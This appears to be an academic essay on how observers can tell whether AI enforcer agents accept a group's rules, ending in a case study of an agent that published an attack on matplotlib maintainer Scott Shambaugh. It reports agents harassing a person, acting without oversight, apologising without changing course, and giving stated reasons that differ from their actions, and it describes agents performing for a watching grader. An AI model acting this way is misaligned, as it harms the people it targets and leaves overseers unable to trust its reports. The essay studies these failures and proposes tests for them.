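The study also bears on how penalised agents respond. In Hart's church example, most of the men told to take off their hats agree that the criticism is justified, and their agreement is part of the evidence that the group has a rule. An AI agent may accept false criticism as readily as true criticism. If the enforcer docks a colleague that labelled everything, and the colleague apologises and promises to do better, the apology does little to show that the deduction was justified.

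An instruction can make agents much firmer. Mao and colleagues told two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, to demand new and independently checkable evidence before reversing any verified work. Across four programs for running agents, the share of runs with damage fell from 42% to 13%. An operator could sensibly give the enforcer the same instruction, but an observer would then have to attribute some of its firmness to the operator.

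### Apologies and later choices

An enforcer that learns of its mistake might also apologise. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents' later actions match their apologies. They paired agents running on the same model and had them play a prisoner's dilemma in which players try to avoid penalty points. In the standard version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets none and the cooperator gets 10.

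The researchers told each pair of agents how the previous round had supposedly gone. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and gave a reason for its decision. After seeing each other's answers, both agents chose whether to cooperate. The study covered four models and 8,640 games.

Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 99% of the time in the round after it had exploited its partner and apologised. GPT-5.5 did so 96% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 73% and Mistral Large 3 48%. Claude cooperated only 41% of the time when it had not apologised, so its apologies carried some information about what it would do next. Mistral's apologies could be misleading, since after both players had defected it cooperated 49% of the time if it apologised and 94% if it didn't. In 30 games, the only history in the prompt was a round in which Mistral had cooperated and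 its partner had defected. Mistral apologised in all of them, and all of them ended with both players defecting.

In a second experiment, agents could back up an apology by taking on some of the partner's penalty points. This did not reliably make the apology more informative about what the agent would do next. After exploiting its partner, Mistral offered compensation in all 30 games but cooperated next in only 18 of them. Claude offered it in 14 of 30 and cooperated next in 5 of those 14. GPT-5.5 offered it in 29 and cooperated next every time.

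These are associations, since the agents chose when to apologise, but they are enough to show that an observer should not count an apology as a withdrawal. The same goes for the apology from an AI agent that had publicly attacked a software maintainer. To withdraw the sanction, the enforcer has to return the allowance, and it should then not sanction the next colleague whose label the software loses.

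### A test that crosses penalties with objections

Mao and colleagues' tasks contain only false accusations, so a model that never changed finished work would do no damage in any of them, even if it would also ignore a real fault. They suggest adding warranted accusations. A similar test for an enforcer would combine correct and mistaken penalties with valid and invalid objections. A penalty counts as correct here if the job lacked a label, even if the amount is wrong. An objection is valid if it is true and gives the enforcer a reason, under the group's rules, to change the penalty.

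| | Valid objection | Invalid objection |
|---|---|---|
| **The job had no label** | "The agreed penalty is a minute, and you took a week." The enforcer should reduce the deduction. | "Nobody reads the labels." The enforcer should keep the deduction. |
| **The job had a label** | "The backup log shows the label." The enforcer should check and withdraw the deduction. | "I'm having a difficult week." The enforcer need not withdraw for this reason, but it may check the log again and find its mistake. |

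The test needs both rows because an enforcer might ignore what its colleagues say and reread the backup log whenever one of them complains. It would correctly withdraw every mistaken deduction but never reduce an excessive one, because the log would only show that the label was missing. An enforcer that gives in to every complaint would also withdraw correct deductions.

The operator should match the valid and invalid objections for tone, length and confidence, and have the same speakers make both kinds. Otherwise the enforcer might do well just by deferring to polite or senior colleagues. Some of the invalid objections should cite false evidence, such as a backup log that does not show the label as claimed, so that the enforcer has to check it.

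The right response is less clear when nobody can check the evidence than in Mao and colleagues' tasks, where the agents had good reason to leave verified work alone. A penalty is an accusation, and if the enforcer can no longer support the accusation because the log is gone, it would be reasonable to suspend the deduction until someone finds a copy.

A simple score is the share of valid objections after which the enforcer withdraws or reduces the penalty, minus the share of invalid objections to correct penalties after which it does so. Take two invented agents:

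- The first gives way after 90% of valid objections and 85% of invalid ones, so it scores 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05.
- The second gives way after 80% of valid objections and 10% of invalid ones, so it scores 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

When the agent that scores 0.05 withdraws a sanction, that is almost no evidence that the objection was valid. If half of all objections are valid, the chance that its withdrawal followed a valid one is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85), or 51%. For the agent that scores 0.70, the chance is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10), or 89%. An observer who tried only valid objections would miss this difference and prefer the agent that scores 0.05, because it corrects more of its errors.

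With 20 objections of each kind, a score of 0.05 means 18 withdrawals against 17, a difference that could easily be chance, while a score of 0.70 means 16 against 2. The observer should also look at the two rates separately, because the scripted program, which never withdraws anything, and an agent that always does would both score zero.

A high score is strong evidence against the view that the enforcer is following a script, which had been the leading explanation for perfectly consistent enforcement. The score is less informative if training rewarded the enforcer for hearing appeals fairly, since it might then do well only because it expects a grader to be watching.

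### People who go on punishing regardless

People often punish rigidly, so it may seem unfair to expect this much of an AI agent. *Evolution of flexibility and rigidity in retaliatory punishment* (Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that people retaliate with little regard for whether it works, yet adapt readily when others punish them. The researchers studied this with evolutionary analysis, computer simulations and an experiment, all based on a game between a thief and a victim.

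Both players could benefit from being flexible, because opponents differ, but flexibility is also risky. Suppose that the victim loses something each time they punish a theft. A victim who learns from experience may notice these losses and give up before the thief has learned to stop. The thief then learns that stealing works. If the victim instead punishes every theft, whatever happens, the thief has nothing to gain by persisting. Morris and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how the two players learn.

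An earlier simulation by Cushman, one of the co-authors, shows how such a difference could evolve. The simulated agents learned from rewards during their lives, while natural selection shaped what they found rewarding. They typically evolved a bias to punish thieves that was too strong to unlearn. They also evolved a bias against stealing, but it was weak enough to change quickly with experience.

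An agent that is rigid in this way is indifferent to results, but it can still accept a rule. A shopkeeper may ban the same shoplifter every month, although he always comes back. If someone shows her a recording in which another customer takes the goods, she lifts the ban. She cares whether he stole, even though she doesn't much care whether her bans work. Rawls's official, who has an innocent man imprisoned during a wave of robberies, is the reverse case. He would stop if the robberies continued anyway, but proof of the man's innocence wouldn't change his mind, because he already knows the man is innocent.

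For Hart, deviating from a rule is itself the reason for criticism, so a penalty can still be justified even if it changes no one's behaviour. In the crossed test, "docking me won't make me add labels" should therefore count as an invalid objection, unless the group has a metanorm against useless penalties.

People can be indifferent to reasons too. Someone who has publicly accused a neighbour of breaking a rule may accept the rule but refuse, out of pride, to look at the evidence. Similarly, one refusal by an AI agent shouldn't be treated as proof that it doesn't accept a rule. It would be fair to compare the agent with people who plainly accept a rule and take the same test, and they would probably score well below perfect.

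### Whether stated reasons are the actual ones

An enforcer that names the rule and the breach may not have acted because of either. In Ufeoshi and colleagues' first experiment, agents explained their decisions about apologising by choosing from six reasons, including remorse, politeness and repairing trust. Agents that chose the same reason then behaved very differently. In games with some earlier history, after an agent had exploited its partner and said it wanted to repair trust, both players cooperated next in about 74% of Claude's games and 23% of Mistral's. Both defected in about half of Mistral's games.

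The agents' messages also sometimes conflicted with their choices. One Claude agent suggested that both players cooperate from then on, but defected while its partner cooperated. Another described mutual defection as cooperation. These mismatches cast doubt on the stated reasons but don't prove them false. Ufeoshi and colleagues do not conclude that the agents were lying, since the agents may have misdescribed the options or chosen inconsistently. The stated reasons also explained the apology, not the next move, so an agent could sincerely apologise to repair trust and then decide that cooperating was too risky.

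In about 11.5% of its runs in Mao and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 correctly cited the evidence that supported the existing work and then damaged the work anyway. These were more than half of the runs in which it did damage. Weaker models more often accepted the blame and acted accordingly. An agent can therefore describe the evidence accurately without acting on it, and a stronger model's fluent explanation is not necessarily a better guide to what it will do next.

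An operator can check an enforcer's stated reason by changing the fact it cites. Suppose the enforcer says it withdrew a deduction because the backup log showed the label. The operator gives a fresh copy of the enforcer the same case and the same objection, but with a backup log that shows no label. If the copy keeps the deduction, the log probably did matter. If the copy still withdraws it and gives a different explanation, the log probably wasn't the reason for the first withdrawal. The operator should repeat the comparison several times. Even an unreliable explanation is useful, because it identifies a fact to change. If an enforcer says only that its colleague was uncooperative, the operator has no specific fact to test.

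## Zealous enforcement, and the agent that attacked a software maintainer

An enforcer that rejects every appeal might not care whether its penalties are justified, or it might care so much about labels that no excuse seems good enough. We often call people of the second kind zealots, and they can seem to accept a rule more fully than anyone else.

### What makes enforcement zealous

Zealotry is enforcement that ignores exceptions, extends the rule to things it doesn't cover, and treats moderation as an offence. Suppose the group exempts jobs shorter than five seconds from the labelling rule. A zealous enforcer docks a colleague for a four-second job anyway. It then demands labels on messages and temporary files, which the rule never covered. When another colleague suggests that a warning would have been enough, the enforcer docks that colleague too, for being too lenient.

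A strict enforcer does none of this. It may take four weeks' allowance for a false label, but it leaves exempt jobs alone and doesn't object if its colleagues are more lenient. A traffic warden who tickets every car that is one minute over the limit is strict, but becomes a zealot if they also ticket cars outside the parking zone and report other wardens for giving warnings.

One excessive sanction is not enough to show zealotry, because it could come from a misreading of the log or an angry message in the prompt. An observer would need to see the enforcer ignore an exception it knew about, preferably more than once. The penalties don't have to be heavy. An agent can be a zealot even if it only sends polite, harmless notes, as long as it sends one about every missing label, including those on exempt jobs, and another to everyone who fails to send such notes.

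The deduction from the lenient colleague is the oddest of the three. On Shapiro's account, people who accept a rule do not criticise others for criticising violations. The zealot criticises people who fail to do so, which amounts to enforcing a metanorm that makes enforcement compulsory. Hart's account contains no such metanorm. A churchgoer can take off his hat, think that everyone ought to, and still say nothing to a stranger who keeps his on. The deduction is therefore evidence about which metanorm the enforcer accepts, but little evidence about the enforcer's attitude to labels.

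### Hare's fanatic

The best case for reading zealotry as deep acceptance comes from the British moral philosopher R. M. Hare, in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). Hare held that anyone who says a person ought to be treated a certain way must say the same of every relevantly similar case, including the one in which they are that person. In his example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. If B says he ought to imprison A, he has to agree that C ought to imprison him. Most people in B's position would not agree, so they would have to give up the judgement about A.

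The argument fails against anyone who is willing to suffer the treatment. Hare's fanatic is a Nazi who thinks that Jews ought to be killed, and who would think the same of himself and his family if he discovered that they were Jewish. Hare expected nearly all actual Nazis to change their minds if they discovered this. The few who did not would be putting an ideal above everyone's interests, including their own, and he thought this kind of argument could not persuade them.

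By Hart's test, the fanatic accepts his monstrous principle about as fully as anyone could. He would criticise himself for falling foul of it and think the criticism justified. In Baurmann's terms, he has both the compliance preference and the enforcement preference. Self-interest is also a poor explanation of his zeal, since he is willing to suffer.

An operator could adapt Hare's test by showing the enforcer an unlabelled job that seems to belong to a colleague, letting it choose a penalty, and then revealing that the job was its own. Unlike Hare's Nazi, who has everything to lose by answering honestly, a language model loses nothing by writing "dock me as well", so the operator should actually cut the enforcer's computing allowance, give it work that needs the computing time, and see whether it tries to get the allowance back.

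Passing the test would show that the enforcer is committed to some principle, but not necessarily to the group's rule. Against sceptics who thought that a rule could not bind anyone if its exceptions couldn't be listed in advance, Hart wrote that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless…' is still a rule". The zealot makes the opposite mistake and treats the rule as if it had no exceptions. If the exemption for short jobs is part of the labelling rule, an enforcer that knowingly ignores it is enforcing a simpler rule of its own, much like the enforcer with a private rule about busy hours. Its colleagues can expect it to label its own jobs, but they can't rely on it not to sanction them for following the rule they agreed on.

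### Enforcement as display

Zeal is conspicuous, so it may also be a way to impress people. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) proposes a model of how this could work. Some people gain by being trustworthy, perhaps because they will deal with the same partners again, while others gain more by cheating. The circumstances that reward trustworthiness may also make punishing others less of a net loss. For example, someone with long-term partners benefits more from deterring selfishness among them. The reputation earned by punishing may then make up for the loss for trustworthy people but not for cheats, in which case observers have good reason to trust punishers.

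The researchers tested this with a two-stage game. In the first stage, a player learned that someone had been selfish towards another person, and could pay to punish the selfish person. In the second, a new player who knew whether the first player had punished decided how much money to entrust to them. The money grew when it was transferred, and the first player decided how much to give back. Punishers received more than non-punishers and also returned more. When players could also help someone directly, they punished less often. Observers then treated punishment as a weaker sign of trustworthiness, and it was in fact a weaker sign.

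On average, the punishers in this experiment were as trustworthy as they appeared, so someone can punish to make a good impression and still deserve it. But the model depends on punishment being less of a burden for the trustworthy, and that may not hold for AI agents. If a denunciation takes every agent a few seconds of computing, an agent that would cheat can denounce others as readily as one that would not, and observers can't use denunciations to tell them apart.

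Other people enforce norms that they privately reject. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) asked participants to taste and rate samples of wine. They were shown ratings, supposedly from others in the group, that strongly favored one sample over another, although both were the same wine. Many participants went along with the group, but a lone dissenter did not. Participants then rated one another as judges of wine. Those who had conformed rated the dissenter more harshly when the group would see their ratings than when the ratings were private. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, which used a meaningless piece of academic prose that the rest of the group had praised.

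Willer and colleagues think that conformers do this because they worry that others will see they are only conforming. Anyone can go along with a group to avoid trouble, but criticising a dissenter suggests real conviction. In their third study, observers judged people who enforced a norm to be more sincere supporters of it.

This complicates Hart's test. A taxpayer suspected of paying only from fear can criticise the neighbours to remove the suspicion. So the pressure that makes compliance poor evidence of acceptance can make criticism poor evidence too. An AI agent that expects a grader to reward signs of commitment is in a similar position.

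### Whether display rules out acceptance

Hart allows almost any motive for accepting a rule, so a wish to impress does not by itself show that an enforcer fails to accept it. Whether the sanction is evidence of acceptance depends on how that wish leads to it. An enforcer that wants to look vigilant may read the log closely and penalize whoever left off a label. The missing label is still its reason for choosing that colleague and that penalty. Another enforcer with the same wish may penalize whichever colleague is easiest to accuse, using the label only as a pretext.

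The conformers in the wine experiment are harder to classify, but at most they accepted a norm about what to say in front of the others. They rated the wine as the group did and criticised someone who did not. This could suggest that they had accepted a norm of praising the wine, since Hart doesn't require them to believe that the group was right. But they were milder in private, where the dissenter had broken any such norm just as much. If the breach had been their reason for criticising the dissenter, it should have lowered their private opinion as well.

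An operator could make the same comparison with two fresh copies of the enforcer, telling one that colleagues will see its deductions and the other that nobody will. If only the copy with an audience pursues exempt jobs and lenient colleagues, its zeal is probably for show. Both copies might still make the ordinary deductions, which would be evidence that the agent accepts the rule. If the copies behave alike, the result is less informative, because an agent may suspect that someone is always watching.

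### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh for violating what it presented as a basic norm of his community. Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. He had found a way to speed up a small piece of the library, measured the gain and written up the task for someone else to do. He says in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that this took longer than making the change himself would have. The project reserves such tasks for new programmers, who can learn from them with the maintainers' help. It also requires a human in the loop for new code, to limit the burden on its volunteers.

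An agent called MJ Rathbun made and submitted the change. The agent ran on OpenClaw, which lets a language model act on its own through online accounts and was then weeks old. Shambaugh closed the submission, noting that the agent's website identified it as an AI and that "this issue is intended for human contributors".

Rathbun (2026), in *Two Hours of War*, lists what the agent did next under the heading "Counterattack". It searched Shambaugh's record and found at least seven accepted improvements to matplotlib's speed. One had made some code 25% faster. The agent had measured a 36% gain from its own change, and it called the difference in treatment hypocrisy. It published a blog post titled *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story* and linked to it in a comment on the closed submission. In the comment, which Willison (2026) quotes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on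 Me*, the agent told Shambaugh to judge the code, not the coder, and added, "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

The accusation assumes that maintainers should judge code on its merit, whoever wrote it. In its log, the agent blamed the refusal on ego and insecurity, and concluded that "research is weaponizable" and that one should fight back. It planned to watch whether Shambaugh responded, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents to support rights for AI contributors.

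Shambaugh replied under the submission. He explained the policy, said that a personal attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, and suggested that anyone who disagreed with a decision should first ask for an explanation. The agent then published an apology. In the text that survives in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), the agent admits that its response was "personal and unfair" and that it had not upheld the project's code of conduct, and promises to read projects' policies before contributing. The apology's web address is dated 11 February, the same as the log's, but Mossdorf, in *WTF*, a report for the German technology site heise, dates the apology a day later. The original attack was still online when Mossdorf wrote.

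After further discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having, so they would not have merged it from anyone. Even so, about a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to the agent's own blog.

### The operator and the persona file

The agent's operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously. In the account Shambaugh published, the operator describes the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent was to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog often about its work. The operator mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it "you should act more professional". The operator denies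 ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterward and did not explain why.

The operator also shared the agent's persona file, a page of plain English that the agent reads at the start of each session. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, call things out and support free speech. Under "Don't stand down", it tells the agent to push back when it is right and not to let humans or AIs bully it. The agent could edit the file. The operator does not know when "Don't stand down" was added or whether the agent had changed the wording, and says the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on.

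Shambaugh gives odds of 75% that the agent acted autonomously, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. The agent's pace is part of the evidence for autonomy. It was active day and night for 59 hours, and Shambaugh found that it published the attack eight hours into that stretch. It researched him and wrote posts of about 1,000 words, with obvious factual errors, faster than a person could have by hand. It also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be strange for a troll.

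However, the operator remains anonymous, could have sent instructions at any time during those 59 hours, and may have invented the persona file. No outsider has logs of what the agent did beyond GitHub, where matplotlib's developers work. Before the operator came forward, Willison thought that an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but also that a person could easily prompt one to do it. The 5% is for the possibility that a person only pretended to be an agent. By one estimate, people doing this accounted for about half the activity on Moltbook.

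If the operator ordered the attack, it is mainly evidence about the operator's attitude. The agent would resemble an enforcer whose operator has told it whom to dock. If the agent acted autonomously, the history of the persona file also matters. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote some of the lines and the agent added or changed others. A line the agent added after reflecting on earlier disputes would be some evidence of a standing commitment, but one it picked up from other agents' posts on Moltbook would be much weaker, because the agent might have copied any striking phrase.

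### Whom the agent attacked, and how hard

Shambaugh followed matplotlib's rules when he closed the submission without reviewing the code, but he broke the norm the agent invoked, that open-source projects should care about the code and not its author. An observer who knew only the project's policy would think the agent had attacked someone who complied, just as an observer who knew only the labelling rule would misread a deduction for running a long job at noon. The agent did not invent this norm for the occasion. Many programmers hold it, which may be partly why so many commenters agreed with the agent.

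They would not all apply it to this task, though. Shambaugh had written the task as an exercise, and a teacher who sets an exercise has no use for a professional's correct answer. The agent applied a norm about choosing code to a decision about who should get some practice. It ignored a plausible exception and widened the norm's scope, which are two of the marks of zealotry. It came close to the third when it dismissed the idea of protecting the community as a cover for ego, because it was treating the maintainers' reason for restraint as part of the offence. But Shambaugh knows of no other attacks, and one episode doesn't establish that the agent was a zealot.

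The policy was matplotlib's, so an agent objecting to it could have criticised the project. Instead, the agent wrote about Shambaugh, the one person who had turned down its code. It stood to gain if he gave in, or if other maintainers became reluctant to close its submissions. In a third-party punishment game, the experimenter removes interests like these. Here, both self-interest and the merit norm gave the agent reason to target Shambaugh, so its choice of target cannot show which motivated it.

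The agent's claims about Shambaugh's motives are worse evidence for acceptance. He had said that the task was for humans, which didn't suggest that he felt threatened by AI, as the agent claimed. The agent's later promise to read policies before contributing suggests that it hadn't read matplotlib's. It may have sincerely misunderstood why he closed the submission, but it could have found out in less time than it spent searching his past work.

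The agent lost very little when Shambaugh closed the submission. It had spent a short time on a small optimisation, and it could submit code elsewhere. In response, it published an essay of about 1,100 words that gave his full name and made claims about his character. Its log described the result as a permanent public record. A future employer might find the essay, or another AI agent might find it and repeat the claims.

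The agent knew of at least one milder response. It began with the public attack and, in its log, listed an appeal to the other maintainers as something to consider later, "if the gatekeeping continues". Most people who want a decision reversed would ask for a reason, then appeal, and go public only if both failed. An appeal could have got the code reviewed, as the merit norm requires, whereas an essay about the reviewer's insecurity mostly hurts the reviewer.

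The publicity is weaker evidence than it looks because the operator had told the agent to blog frequently and to document its dealings on GitHub. The agent normally responded to almost anything with a blog post. The instructions explain why it wrote about the closed submission, but not why it researched Shambaugh's history, made accusations, or left a link where he would see it.

### Consistency and the apology

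Only one attack by the agent is known, so an observer can't compare how it treated similar offenders. It submitted code to many projects, and other maintainers may also have rejected its work because it was an AI. If they did and the agent didn't object, its outrage at Shambaugh was selective. But it might equally have met no similar refusal, or it might have learned to keep quiet.

Before submitting the change, the agent worked out when the faster method was safe, found three places in the code that met the condition, and measured the gain. Someone who cared about the merit of code would do the same, but so would any competent coding agent told to fix things. The agent was much less careful when it compared its work with Shambaugh's. The 36% and 25% figures came from different pieces of code, and a reviewer can't judge from a percentage alone how much either change is worth to the library's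 users.

The maintainers' final verdict happened to create something like Hare's test. They judged the code itself and found the gain too fragile, so the norm that the agent had invoked now supported rejecting its code. If the agent really wanted maintainers to judge code on merit, it should have been able to say that they were right to refuse on this ground. It doesn't mention this in its log or its apology, but it may have written both before the verdict.

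The apology is the main evidence of how the agent responded to justification. Besides regretting its tone, the agent concedes that maintainers set limits for good reasons, and names review burden, community goals and trust. Shambaugh had given nearly the same reasons in his reply, and had also recommended asking for clarification, as the apology does. Perhaps his explanation persuaded the agent. But a model that gives way to any objection would have written much the same apology, and a language model can easily repeat a critic's reasons whether or not they have changed what it will do.

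The agent apologised after public criticism, and probably after its operator told it to be more professional, so the reasons, the criticism or the instruction could each have prompted the apology. An observer would have learned more if the agent had apologised after a private explanation from someone with no authority over it, before anyone else had complained.

The agent also left the attack online, which counts against a change of mind. The post was the penalty, and the apology did not withdraw it. The agent could probably have removed the post, since it published its own posts and, on the day of the attack, had deleted and reposted a GitHub comment to fix a faulty link. Shambaugh takes the post staying up as a sign that no operator was supervising, since a person who wanted to make peace would probably have thought to take it down. The agent may not have connected the apology with the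 post. Some people leave a retracted article up to keep the record complete, but they put the correction on the article itself.

### Three readings of the attack

The agent may have accepted a norm that maintainers should judge code on its merit, and attacked Shambaugh for breaking it. This reading assumes the agent meant what it said, and it explains why the agent made a specific accusation that strangers could recognise and agree with. The harshness of the attack doesn't rule this reading out, because people who accept a norm often over-punish. It is harder to explain why the agent accused Shambaugh before asking for his reason, since someone who thinks a refusal lacked a good reason would normally want to know what the reason was.

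Retaliation explains the order better. On this reading, the agent attacked because Shambaugh had blocked it, and would have done so whether or not he had broken any norm. The references to war, counterattack and fighting back in the log support this, but such language is also common in the online quarrels on which language models train, so it is weak evidence of anything like a grudge. Retaliation need not involve anger. An agent that responds to obstacles by applying pressure would behave the same way, and Shambaugh describes the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The apology fits this reading less well, unless the agent gave up because the pressure had failed.

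The third possibility is that the agent was performing its persona. The file described it as brilliant and included instructions to call things out and not to back down when right. A model continuing this character's story after a rejection might well produce an indignant essay. After the operator asked for professionalism, the same model produced a professional-sounding apology. In both posts, on this account, the model wrote what the character would write in the circumstances. This does not explain why the agent acted on the combative lines but neglected the line labeled the only real rule, which forbids being an asshole and leaking private information.

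An agent with a persona can still accept a rule, just as a trained agent can, but this file has nothing about judging code on merit. It calls for boldness, and a bold agent could take up whatever grievance came next.

Retaliation and performance together seem more likely than acceptance, and they are hard to tell apart because the agent's persona was one that would retaliate. Some invented figures illustrate how much the order of events matters. Suppose that the agent acted autonomously, that the three readings start out equally likely, and that an agent would attack before asking for a reason with probability 0.1 if it accepted the merit norm, 0.5 if it was retaliating and 0.4 if it was performing. The probability of acceptance then falls from 0.33 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.4) = 0.10. Shambaugh put the chance that the agent was autonomous at 75%, so the probability that it attacked on its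 own and from acceptance is 0.75 × 0.10, or about 0.08. Public debate concentrated on whether the agent had acted alone, but on these figures, certainty that it had would raise that probability only to 0.10.

### The evidence that is missing

The most useful missing document is the edit history of the persona file, which Shambaugh asked for before the operator came forward. It would show whether "Don't stand down" was in the file from the start and who added it. The agent's private messages to its operator would also help, because they are the closest equivalent to the private ratings in the wine experiment. If the agent told its operator that the closure was reasonable but told its readers that it was prejudice, its public outrage was insincere. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so it is unclear which model wrote the attack, or whether the same one wrote the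 apology.

Those records might also show when the operator's instruction arrived. In a later comment, the agent wrote that its operator's guidance had come only after the incident, which supports the operator's story. But the agent also claimed that it had deployed itself and given itself the guidance, and Shambaugh advises against relying much on such a confused statement.

It also matters whether the agent had ever defended the merit norm when its own code was not at stake. If its earlier posts had complained about maintainers who ignored good work by human beginners, its accusation against Shambaugh would look much more like the application of a norm it already held.

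Without those records, a researcher could still rebuild the situation with fresh agents and the published persona file, and vary one thing at a time. The readings predict different results:

| Change to the situation | If the agent accepts the merit norm | If it retaliates | If it performs the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maintainer closes another contributor's good code without reviewing it | It objects | It says nothing | It may object, if calling things out suits the character |
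| A maintainer reviews the agent's own code and rejects it for a sound technical reason | It accepts the decision | It attacks | It may argue, since the character thinks it is brilliant |
| "Don't stand down" and the other combative lines are missing from the file | It objects, probably more mildly | It still attacks | It accepts the closure or asks a polite question |
| The agent is the maintainer, and a human submits the best code for a task reserved for AI agents | It reviews the code | It has nothing to avenge, so this case reveals little | It does whatever the new role suggests |

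The last row comes closest to Hare's question, because the agent has to apply its principle where doing so would disadvantage AI agents. The researcher would have to run each case many times, and with several models, since nobody knows which one was running that night. The results would show what agents like MJ Rathbun tend to do, but could not establish why this one attacked the maintainer.
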